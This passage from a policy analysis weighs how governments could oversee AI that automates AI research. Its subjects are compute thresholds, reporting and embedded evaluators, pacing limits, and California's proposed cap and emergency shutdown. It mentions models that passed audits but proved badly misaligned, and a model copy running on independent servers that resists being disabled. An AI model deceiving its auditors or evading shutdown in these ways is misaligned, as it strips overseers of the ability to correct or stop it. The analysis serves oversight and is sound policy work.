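The rule would still cover the most capable models, because leading companies keep using more training compute. It would miss developers that reach a dangerous capability a year or two later at much lower cost. This gap matters most for dangers that don't depend on having the most capable model, such as help with building a biological weapon.

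Lawmakers already know about this weakness. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, as PYMNTS's *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill* reports. California passed a different law in 2025 that also relies on a compute threshold. Its drafters acknowledged that such thresholds were an imperfect starting point, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025).

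The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. But a threshold that fell sixfold each year would drop from 10^25 operations to about 1.3 × 10^21 in five years, which a single modern AI chip can perform in a few weeks. It would then cover a huge number of harmless models. A better approach is to use compute to decide which models to examine first, and then judge them by what they can do. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, reports that an expert group advising the state recommended considering risk evaluations and a model's effects after release, as well as its size.

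A training threshold also reveals little about recursive self-improvement, because it doesn't count the compute a company spends on running AI researchers.

### Making automated research visible

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues proposed that governments prioritize finding out how far AI research has been automated, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

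Under the first priority, companies would report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms are improving and how they supervise AI used in important research decisions. They would also report incidents involving internal models. Governments could require independent evaluators to test a model before a company uses it internally, or place evaluators inside the company. The paper compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants.

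Most of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues would probably welcome such measures. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would amplify other AI risks, and in 17 they worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Almost all favoured measures based on transparency.

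Interviewees were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One objection was that a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the real danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. A former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another interviewee warned that a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless.

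These interviews show how some well-informed people reason, but not what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. They invited 182 people in all, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews took place before the 2026 incidents, which may have changed some minds.

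### Slowing down and preparing

Chan and colleagues' second priority includes limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Such a limit would directly protect time for testing, but it requires an agreed measure of capability. METR's estimates for Anthropic were above or below 1.5x depending on the method used to analyse benchmarks, so the choice of method could determine whether a company met a limit set at that level.

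Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that several industry leaders endorsed the idea, while President Trump described calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In a report on their letter, the policy institute IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

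A slower pace would give people more time to test models and review research, and more experience with each generation of models. It wouldn't correct a misaligned model, and a badly designed pause could lead to a later jump in capabilities. A general promise to slow down is hard to keep when a company can't see what its rivals are doing, so several proposals combine pacing with verification.

A safety case is a written argument, supported by test results, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring developers to produce one before they continue training a model could tie the pace of development to evidence, since a three-month test would take three months however fast the research was going. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest letting companies continue only if they have adequate safeguards, such as close monitoring of automated research. However, the evidence in a safety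 case can be wrong. Anthropic's audits before release would have supported a safety case for models that later turned out to be badly misaligned.

The paper also warns that governments could abuse the power to slow research, for example by restraining every company except a favoured one. This risk is a good reason for courts or independent bodies to review such decisions, though they would have to do so quickly.

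The third priority is adaptation, in case a rapid acceleration happens anyway. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans, stronger defences against biological attacks and safeguards against officials using advanced AI to seize power. Governments would need to prepare these in advance, because they can take years to set up. Most would also be useful if progress were slow.

### California's proposed cap

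On 18 November 2026, Newsom presented recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. In the podcast episode *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which supports the plan, Wiblin describes the cap as a limit on the compute a company can devote to AI that does AI research. The authorities could impose the cap if this research carried catastrophic risks, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

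Such a cap addresses the feedback loop more directly than a training threshold does, but efficiency gains would weaken it in the same way. If the compute needed to run each AI researcher fell by two-thirds every year, a company could run nine times as many after two years without exceeding the cap. The state would have to keep lowering the cap or take the number and ability of the AI researchers into account. The disclosure rule would help if companies also reported how much work they got from the compute.

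How a law defines recursive self-improvement will also matter. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes it as a scenario in which an AI model can design its successor without human input. If a law used that definition, a company could avoid the cap by keeping one person nominally involved. The definition also wouldn't cover AI that makes human researchers much faster, which is what METR found at Anthropic.

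The plan would also give companies 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. At ten times the earlier pace, 15 days would allow 150 days' worth of progress before the state learned of a problem, and 48 hours would allow 20 days' worth. Licensed evaluators would test models throughout development and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators, at least, would then avoid the problem with METR's report on Anthropic.

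The state could also order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it. Al Bayan reports that the state acknowledges in its plan that a model already running on independent servers elsewhere would be hard to disable. More efficient models would be even harder to disable, because a copy that needs only a few chips is easier to hide than one that needs a data centre.

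The recommendations have no legal force, and the legislature wasn't due to return until 7 December. Wiblin argues that limits on self-improvement must be in place within three to six months, or nine at most, because AI might be able to do nearly all the work of building its successors by the summer of 2027. His forecast is an early one, and he advocates the plan. If he is right, even a legislature that acts quickly would have little time to write a workable definition.
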